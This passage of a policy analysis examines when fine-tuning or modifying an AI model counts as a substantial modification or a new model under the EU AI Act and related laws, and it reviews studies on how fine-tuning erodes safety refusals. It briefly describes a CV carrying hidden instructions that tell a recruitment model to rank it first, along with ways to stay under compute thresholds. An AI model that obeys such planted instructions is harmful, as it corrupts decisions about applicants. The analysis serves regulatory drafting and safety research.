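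CERRE recommends that official guidance set a higher threshold for substantial modifications. New functions would count if they create new or greater risks, and changes in behaviour would count if they significantly affect performance or qualities such as bias and robustness. It also warns against a definition so broad that providers stop improving their systems. That concern is reasonable, but the paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition.

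CERRE lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that may alter a system's risks, along with new system prompts, replaced output filters and weaker human oversight. Being on the list does not make every fine-tune a substantial modification. The list identifies changes for a provider to examine, and the provider must still work out how each one affects compliance.

### Whether a plan can cover manual retraining

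Article 43(4) contains an exemption that resembles an FDA plan. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, most obviously those that update themselves from user feedback. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

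In most fine-tuning, engineers collect data, train a new version, test it and release it, and the model stays fixed until the next round. The AI Act is unclear on whether a provider that plans such changes in advance can avoid a new assessment for each one.

**The narrow reading** limits the exemption to systems that learn by themselves. Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn, and recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes them as automatically adapting how they function. A model that engineers retrain on a schedule does not adapt automatically. If the legislators had meant to exempt all planned changes, they would have had little reason to mention learning.

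**The broad reading** relies on the definition in Article 3(23), which covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. This condition applies to every high-risk system, whether or not it learns by itself, so a planned manual retraining is not a substantial modification and does not need the exemption in Article 43(4). On this reading, Article 43(4) confirms the rule for systems that change without anyone watching, where readers would most doubt it, and adds a duty to document the changes.

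The broad reading seems better. The narrow reading would let a system update itself without a new assessment but require one if an engineer had checked the same update first. The FDA takes the opposite view of the risk, treating automatic updates as the more complex case. When CERRE discusses a vendor's upgrade, it also keeps the two routes separate, considering both whether the initial assessment anticipated the change and whether the exemption for continued learning covers it.

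But no court appears to have settled the point, and a provider that relies on the broad reading takes a legal risk. It can reduce this risk by documenting manual retraining as thoroughly as Article 43(4) requires for systems that continue to learn. It should also keep test results for each release showing that the new version still meets the requirements and serves the same purpose. A change that affects neither compliance nor purpose is not substantial on either reading, even if the plan has no legal effect.

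*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* proposes something similar for its credit agents, whose weights never change. The provider would list every permitted edit in the technical documentation, along with the rule for accepting one. In the paper's simulation, an edit was accepted only if it reduced errors significantly and turned no more than 0.5 per cent of previously correct answers into wrong ones. Of 7,449 proposed edits, 144 were accepted, and none of these increased errors on separate test data. This test was weak because the separate data came from the same stream as the data used to decide which edits to accept. No supervisor has reviewed the legal argument either. Still, the rule shows that a plan can be specific even when nobody knows beforehand which edits the software will propose.

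The Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider might write "we will retrain the model periodically" in its documentation and argue that it foresaw every later change. CERRE says changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and a sentence like that sets no limits. A drafter would do better to follow the FDA's structure and state the data, method, tests and acceptance criteria for each planned change.

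### When a modifier becomes the provider

Article 25(1) sets out three ways in which a company other than the original provider can take over the provider's obligations. Under point (a), it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. Under point (b), it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. Under point (c), it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

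Point (c) can apply even when no one retrains the model. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends CVs and a job description to the model with a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the tool is meant for recruiting, even though the model's weights have not changed.

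The case is less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and HR staff then use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. Nobody decided to deploy the assistant for recruitment. If such use were enough for point (c), a great many ordinary users would become providers.

Companies try to stay out of this category by excluding high-risk uses. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own name, with new prompts and access to customers' documents. The company prohibited high-risk uses in its usage policy and limited them by technical means, and concluded that it was not the provider of a high-risk system. It made this assessment itself, with advice from one author's firm.

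Under point (b), a customer becomes a provider only if its change is substantial. Article 3(23) excludes changes that the original provider foresaw or planned, and it does not require that provider to make the changes itself. A vendor could therefore assess its system on the assumption that customers will retrain it, and specify the data they may use and the tests each version must pass. A customer that stays within those limits would have a good argument that it has not made a substantial modification and so has not become a provider. This is probably the closest the AI Act comes to advance approval of a fine-tune that someone else makes.

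The argument needs an initial conformity assessment, and a general-purpose system that is not high-risk has none. CERRE notes that such systems lack an assessed baseline, so the test for substantial modification does not apply to them in the same way. (A separate test, based mainly on computing power, decides whether a fine-tuned general-purpose model counts as a new model.)

### A recruitment system and four changes to it

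CERRE considers a retailer that buys an AI system to screen job applications. The vendor assessed the system for ranking entry-level retail candidates against a defined competency profile. The retailer's personnel department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never used in training or validation, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates.

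CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and the new data and the video feature may change the system's performance and risks. The retailer would become the provider and have to carry out a conformity assessment, though it may know little about the system's original training. CERRE then considers four smaller changes, closer to what companies do every week.

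**Wider use.** The retailer changes nothing in the software but uses it to rank applicants for all its jobs, including accountants and managers. CERRE regards an expansion within a single Annex III use as ambiguous. The answer depends largely on how the vendor worded its assessment. If the assessment covered "entry-level retail roles", the vendor's tests don't cover ranking accountants, and the purpose has arguably changed. If it covered recruitment for any job in a retail company, the purpose is the same. It is also unclear whether a new use of unaltered software counts as a "change to an AI system". But the retailer would gain little by winning that argument, since the Act separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow its instructions for use.

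**Routine retraining.** The personnel department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The purpose and the type of data stay the same, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Of the four cases, this is the closest to customer fine-tuning.

Suppose the vendor's plan lets customers retrain the system as long as the percentages of men and women it shortlists differ by no more than 3 points on a fixed set of test applications. The original system shortlists 31 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. A retrained version that shortlists 32 and 30 per cent passes, but if it shortlists 33 and 28 per cent, it fails and the retailer keeps the old version. Without a plan, the retailer would have to judge whether a gap of 2 points affects compliance, and a regulator might later disagree.

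Small changes can also add up. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra burden. A plan can serve the same purpose with less effort by requiring every version to be compared with the original as well as the previous one, as the FDA recommends.

**New scoring weights.** The retailer uses the vendor's settings page to give some criteria more weight and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. More weight on uninterrupted employment, for example, could push parents down the ranking. The vendor built the settings page, so it can hardly claim that it did not foresee customers using it, but it may not have assessed the effects. A careful vendor would test the extreme settings and block combinations that fail.

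In the last case, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. CERRE's answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement. The exemption for systems that continue to learn is a poor fit, because the change comes from replacing the model, not from learning. Of the four changes, this looks the most likely to be substantial, unless the vendor planned the replacement and committed to rerunning all the tests.

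Many vendors will have to replace their model because the company that hosts it can shut it down. A vendor whose plan doesn't cover model replacement may then need a new conformity assessment at a time set by the hosting company.

### The near-identical test in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to computer programs. Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification in almost the same terms as the AI Act, as a change made after the product reaches the market that affects its compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies its assessed purpose. The consequence is also similar, since according to the law firm Linklaters, the Act treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market, and whoever makes or commissions the change becomes its manufacturer.

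The definition does not contain the AI Act's exception for changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The Commission's draft guidance brought planning back in through the risk assessment. As CERRE describes it, a software update is substantial if it introduces new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. The draft listed factors to consider in each case, such as whether the update:

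- introduces new threat vectors;
- enables new attack scenarios;
- changes the likelihood or impact of risks the manufacturer had already identified.

A reviewer could ask the same questions about a fine-tune. Suppose a retrained recruitment model is more likely than before to follow instructions that an applicant has hidden in a CV, such as a command to rank it first. The fine-tune has enabled a new attack, even if the model now ranks CVs without hidden instructions better. But the maker of a fine-tune has no list of rewritten functions to start from, whereas the maker of an ordinary software update usually does.

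The European Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance covers the meaning of substantial modification and gives 67 practical examples on the Act as a whole, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. It is not binding, but drafters should check the factors above against it. Most of the Act's obligations take effect on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). CERRE thinks the guidance can help with the AI Act mainly as a method for sorting software changes, because its thresholds concern cybersecurity and the AI Act also covers matters such as bias and human oversight.

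### When the AI Act's rules apply

None of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

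Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A vendor that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to put off retraining it, even if retraining would make it fairer. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

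A recital in the original Act describes a "significant change" for this purpose as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider may have no document setting out the changes it foresaw or planned. Devices with old certificates are in a similar position, so MDCG 2020-3 may be more helpful here than for the rest of the Act.

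The Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines on substantial modification yet, although Article 96 of the AI Act requires them (DATUREX, *Art. 96 AI Act*). It published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that these deal only with which systems are high-risk. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming. A company that drafts a change plan now will probably have to revise it once those guidelines are issued.

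### How the EU rules compare with the FDA's plans

The two systems differ most in who examines the plan before the product goes on sale. An FDA reviewer reads a device maker's plan and can refuse it. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so the plan may go unread outside the company until a regulator asks for it. Outside assessors are involved mainly with regulated products and some biometric systems.

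| | FDA change control plan | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan | The FDA, before it authorises the device | The provider itself for most Annex III uses; a notified body for many regulated products and some biometric systems |
| What they review | The list of changes, the modification protocol and the impact assessment | The planned changes and the technical solutions that keep the system compliant, with no prescribed protocol |
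| What follows from a breach | The device is generally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction | If the change is substantial, the system needs a new conformity assessment; selling it without one can lead to fines, withdrawal or recall |

Endal and colleagues report that fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this lower cap to somewhat larger companies.

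The AI Act is also less strict about departures from the plan. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer lost its advance approval just by using a substitute reference standard. Under the AI Act, such a change no longer counts as planned, but the provider needs a new assessment only if the change affects the retrained system's compliance or purpose. The provider judges this first, using the weaker test results as evidence.

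## When a fine-tuned general-purpose model counts as a new model

A tool that drafts discharge letters is probably not a high-risk system, so the test in Article 3(23) does not apply. But the tool runs on a general-purpose AI model, and the AI Act places separate duties on providers of such models. If fine-tuning the model made the tool's supplier a provider, the supplier would owe those duties itself.

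A model provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, roughly those as capable as the most advanced models, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a count known as its training compute.

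The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set the threshold for how large a modification must be before its maker becomes a provider. The legislators had not settled this. Recital 109 only limits the provider's duties to the modification.

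According to the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a downstream developer becomes a provider only when its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The European Commission has described the one-third compute threshold in two ways. In its guidelines the threshold is only an indication, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* accordingly calls it a rule of thumb. In the Commission's *General FAQ* it seems to be the entire test, since modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. If a fine-tune removes a model's safeguards with very little compute, its maker is not a provider under the FAQ but might be under the guidelines, because the systemic risk has changed. The guidelines are fuller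 and safer to follow. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Lawyers often call the modified version a new model, although Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission seems to avoid saying so. Either way, the modifier has lighter obligations than a company that trained a model from scratch. It has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

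Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so the Commission set fallback thresholds for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's figure. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. The Commission generally regards a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations.

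If a modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold, the modifier takes on the heavier duties too. According to Orrick, these include notifying the Commission under Article 52 and meeting the evaluation and security duties of Article 55. A company might also push a smaller model over 10²⁵ operations by training it further. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's draft of April 2025 expressly covered that case, to prevent companies from avoiding the heavier duties by splitting development between them.

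The guidelines do not appear to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it reports no change to the one-third rule, and the July date is probably a mistake for 2025. The AI Office has also published separate questions and answers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that these cover fine-tuning by others, and that duties may depend on how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system. For a drafter, they are worth reading alongside the guidelines.

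### The arithmetic for an ordinary fine-tune

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, here meaning the weights, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model processes in training. The 6 stands for about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weight should change.

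For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose the letters supplier fine-tunes this model on 5,000 past cases, with notes and letter together averaging 2,000 tokens. That makes 10 million tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The threshold is 500,000 times higher. Training usually passes over the data more than once, but with three passes the threshold would still be about 170,000 times higher. The supplier would need 5 trillion tokens of letters to reach it.

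Orrick treats it as an open question whether successive modifications count together toward the threshold. The answer hardly matters for customers like this one, because a supplier that retrained every week for a century would reach only about 1 per cent of the threshold.

The fallback figures also lie far above a fine-tune of this size:

| Original model | Threshold (operations) | Compared with the supplier's fine-tune |
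|---|---|---|
| The 70-billion-parameter model, compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 times higher |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 8,000 times higher |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 800,000 times higher |

The comparison in the last row assumes a model of the same size. The supplier's fine-tune of a larger model would use proportionally more compute.

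The rule can become much stricter if a developer keeps its training compute secret. The 70-billion-parameter model took less than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the fallback threshold would normally be 3.3 × 10²² operations, about 63 times lower than a third of the model's actual training compute. A company that trained the model further on 100 billion tokens of legal text would use 4.2 × 10²² operations, which is above the fallback threshold but only 2 per cent of the actual one. Such a company should ask the developer for the compute figure before it concludes that it is a provider.

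The formula works best for supervised fine-tuning, where the customer knows how many tokens it supplied. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts also uses compute, and a customer of a hosted service may not see how much. Endal and colleagues report that modifiers can have difficulty estimating compute without information from the original developer.

The Commission expects few current modifications to meet its threshold, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). At the draft stage, according to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

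So an ordinary fine-tune leaves the customer with no duties as a model provider, and nobody has to tell a regulator that the version exists. Orrick considers it unclear who is responsible for a fine-tune below the threshold. Endal and colleagues suggest that a cautious company document every modification anyway, while a more pragmatic one could wait until a change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risks. A company with a change control plan should document every modification, since the plan will already require most of those records.

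### Later training by the original provider

The one-third rule applies only to downstream developers. When the original provider trains its model further, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle and doesn't count as a new model, however much compute the provider uses, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

The April 2025 draft was stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for downstream developers and a similar one for the original model's developer. Hacker and Holweg based their analysis on that draft, so their account of when a developer's own update becomes a new model is out of date.

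The final rule can treat the same training differently depending on who does it. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after pre-training may have made up 40 per cent of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. If so, it used two-thirds as much compute as everything before it, which is twice the threshold. An outside company that did this to someone else's finished model would presumably become a provider, whereas OpenAI's own training is part of the lifecycle of one model.

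The original provider must still keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, but under the lifecycle rule a base model can change a great deal and legally remain the same model. A plan that approves fine-tunes of "model X" therefore has to specify the exact version.

Hosted fine-tuning fits neither category neatly, because the developer runs the training while the customer chooses the data and the goal. The customer is the more natural modifier because it decides what the model should learn. For an ordinary fine-tune, treating the customer or the developer as the modifier does not change who is a provider, but it could for a very large custom training job.

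### Why the Commission counts compute

Compute is easier to measure than most things a regulator might want to know about a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more training compute generally comes with greater capabilities and potential risks. A company can also work out how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips, so it can predict whether a model will cross a compute threshold more easily than it can predict the result of a behavioural test.

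It also spares small firms. In *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. The alternative is to treat every fine-tune as significant until tests show otherwise. Hacker and Holweg think this would fit the Act's focus on risk better, but they doubt that many downstream companies could run the tests.

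The weakness lies in what compute measures. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, tried to work out how much fine-tuning it takes to make a model detectably more capable in general. They used a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that relates training compute to the model's prediction error. They estimated that the error has to fall by about 2 per cent before one can be confident of a real improvement. In their formula, error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of

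0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent. They rounded this to 15 per cent and proposed that fine-tuning above that level count towards the reporting threshold in a US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. Under the same formula, a third more compute would lower the error by about 4 per cent.

On that reasoning, the EU threshold is more than twice as high as it should be. But even a threshold of 15 per cent would be irrelevant to the letters tool. Both figures also concern average error on general text, not whether the model still refuses to help someone make a poison or treats two groups of patients alike. Small fine-tunes can change these behaviours too, sometimes in areas the training data didn't cover.

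A little training can also raise capability on particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a training method that drastically improved results on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny, not as the sole basis for deciding which rules apply to a model. Their argument suits a regulator deciding which new models to examine first, but it gives little support to the one-third rule as the FAQ presents it, because a fine-tune below that threshold gets no further examination.

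### Ways around a compute threshold

A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold can divide the training into instalments, or between companies, so that no single modification reaches it. Pistillo and Villalobos would prevent this by adding together the compute used in the instalments.

Distillation is harder to deal with, because it can give a small model much of a large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a compute saving of up to tenfold when they assess a distilled model.

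Under EU law, the result depends on what the company started with. If it trains a fresh small model on a large model's answers, Hacker and Holweg would treat the product as a new model, and the one-third rule would not apply. If it instead fine-tunes an existing model on those answers, it looks like any other downstream modifier. The letters supplier could fine-tune its model on a thousand sample letters written by a stronger system, and its own training run would use very little compute.

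Developers can also shift compute from training to use by letting a model work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on answers can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. This matters for fine-tunes because a customer may train a model to reason at greater length, so that a small training job greatly increases the compute needed each time someone uses the product.

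### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose to keep the one-third threshold and add a check on risk. Under their "compute and consequence scanning" test, a company that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute becomes a provider unless it has extensive evidence that it should not. A company that uses less must consider what harm the modification could cause, and it becomes a provider if it finds a major new risk.

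The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank the ways a product could fail by how severe each failure would be, how often it would occur and how likely someone would be to detect it. In Hacker and Holweg's version, a significant increase in any risk relevant to the Act triggers the ordinary duties of a model provider, and only a change in systemic risk triggers the heavier ones.

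A machine manufacturer might fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of its own well-curated maintenance records. Hacker and Holweg think such industrial data generally raises no major concern, so the manufacturer would not become a provider. It could still be liable if a wrong instruction injured a worker.

In the other, a publisher trains the model on its news archive, which contains several reports of misconduct at one university. The model learns to connect the university with misconduct and falsely accuses a professor who works there. Hacker and Holweg discuss a very similar case and conclude that a scan would have revealed the danger, because the training data consisted of news reports about real people. The publisher would become a provider, although it used the same amount of compute as the manufacturer.

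The hospital letters are harder to classify. Like the news archive, they are full of personal information, and a dosing mistake could kill someone. But Hacker and Holweg also want liability law and the high-risk rules to cover many of the dangers that come from how a company builds its product, so two competent lawyers could scan the same fine-tune and disagree about how to classify it.

The more serious problem is that a scan finds only what someone thinks to look for. It would catch fine-tuning on hate speech, one of Hacker and Holweg's own examples, but is much less likely to catch a side effect of data that looks harmless. They accept that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model unexpectedly, and they usually want test results as well as a scan when a model is trained on human or AI feedback. Supervised fine-tuning on a customer's own documents needs test results too, because it can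 also change a model unexpectedly.

Their treatment of trade-offs would also need tightening before anyone wrote it into a plan. They would call a modification insubstantial if it reduced several risks and worsened only one, provided the reduced risks mattered most for the intended purpose. A letters fine-tune that invented fewer drug names but refused fewer requests for help with a weapon might then count as insubstantial. Elsewhere they give a better rule, that a substantial increase in a single relevant risk makes a modification substantial.

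The test is still a proposal, and it applies Article 25 by analogy to models the article does not mention. But a developer could adapt it for advance approval by scanning each kind of fine-tune once, publishing the result and stating which tests customers must run.

### How US states treat modified models

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a threshold specifically for fine-tuning. The bill defined "covered models" as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning such a model would have created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A smaller fine-tune would have produced only a "covered model derivative".

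The Californian threshold was a fixed number of operations. It equalled 30 per cent of the compute used to train a 10²⁶-operation model, close to the EU's third, but only 3 per cent for a 10²⁷-operation model. It did not cover fine-tuning, however extensive, of models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether models should be regulated according to their cost and number of computations rather than their actual risks.

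California's later law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ operations, but counts the original training together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not appear to define that phrase. It is also unclear whether a company that adds a small fine-tune to someone else's frontier model must count the original developer's compute as its own. If so, a hospital supplier could fall into the same category as the largest AI companies, which legislators probably did not intend.

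The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so a drafter should work from the amended text.

Colorado's 2024 artificial intelligence act covered AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and it set no compute threshold. The act exempted changes that resulted from a system's continued learning if the deployer had determined them in its initial impact assessment and the technical documentation included them.

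This exemption resembles Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, and in both it is unclear whether retraining by engineers is covered. But in Colorado the deployer (the organisation using the system) or its contractor could set the permitted changes in advance, whereas under the EU provision the provider must do so. The Colorado wording is a useful precedent for a scheme in which customers fine-tune someone else's model, because the customer usually knows best what it will want to change.

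Colorado's definition is a precedent only for drafting. The state postponed the act containing it from February to 30 June 2026, then appears to have replaced that act with a narrower law on automated decisions before the original took effect. Anyone citing the definition as law should check the current statute first.

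## What a fine-tune changes besides its target

Anyone who puts "retraining on a new hospital's letters" on a list of permitted fine-tunes needs to know what else that training will do to the model. One worry is that the model will refuse fewer dangerous requests, because its refusals depend on the same weights as its letters. (People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards on purpose, but a list of permitted fine-tunes mainly concerns customers with ordinary aims.)

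### The 2023 result on ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 5.5 per cent of the requests before training on the Alpaca dataset, and to 31.8 per cent after a single pass through it. Llama 2 went from almost none to between 12 and 19 per cent, depending on the dataset.

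The damage was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. A higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and smaller batches of examples generally made the results worse, so a list that specifies only the data and not the training settings leaves out part of what determines the outcome.

### Medical, legal and financial fine-tunes

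Both of those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same problem. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA adapters for four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
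|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on maths did little harm to any of the models, while training on general instructions harmed all of them. Training on code had almost no effect on Qwen but severely harmed the smaller Llama, so an entry for "fine-tuning on code" in a list of pre-approved changes would be useless unless it also named the base model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in another.

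Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but the share of requests it refused on HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. A supplier who tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

A credit-risk assistant had the reverse problem. After training on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for harmful requests on general benchmarks fell by only 4 percentage points. But it refused none of the prompts designed to draw out unfair lending, and 96 per cent of its answers to them used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision. The original model already did this in 67 per cent of its answers, which the general benchmarks would not have shown either.

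Other medical fine-tunes have had mixed effects on safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medical fine-tune of it. The fine-tune did worse on all six safety measures, including fairness between demographic groups and the handling of contradictory information. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their base models, but UltraMedical was consistently safer than its own.

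Some ordinary fine-tunes do little damage. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports 216 runs on three small models with healthcare, legal and financial data. After standard fine-tuning, the models with prior safety training complied with harmful requests only 3.3 points more often on average, although Gemma-2 2B rose by 10.3 points on healthcare. Gemma also lost 6 to 7 points of factual accuracy on healthcare and finance, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 on law and finance. Llama at first appeared to lose most of its refusals, because the scoring program failed to recognise phrases such as "I'm sorry" when they contained a curly apostrophe.

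Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes through the data and then less common. Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 27 per cent of safety questions before training on maths and 8.5 per cent afterwards. Seth and colleagues trained for only one pass, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

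Some of the apparent harm came from errors by the automated judge. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter also answered dangerous questions that way, and Meta's safety classifier marked many of those answers as unsafe. The choice of benchmark could also reverse a conclusion. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of questions and less safe on another.

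### How well mitigations work

The simplest mitigation is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added between 250 and 1,000 of them to Alpaca in a 2023 study, the rate of the most harmful replies fell from 31.8 per cent to about 20, still far above the original 5.5. Paramkusham later tried something similar, but it raised harmful compliance by 9.6 points on average. This may be because Qi and colleagues used harmful requests paired with refusals, while Paramkusham used replies that people had preferred in ordinary conversations, many of which weren't refusals.

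SafeLoRA takes another approach. It compares a developer's safety-trained model with the raw version, treats the difference in weights as the part that holds the safety behaviour, and adjusts the adapter to disturb that part less. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA, choosing the SafeLoRA version with the fewest harmful answers:

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
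|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, science | 55.4% | 46.3% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 72.8% | 78.1% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7% | 67.8% | 5.7% | 6.6% |

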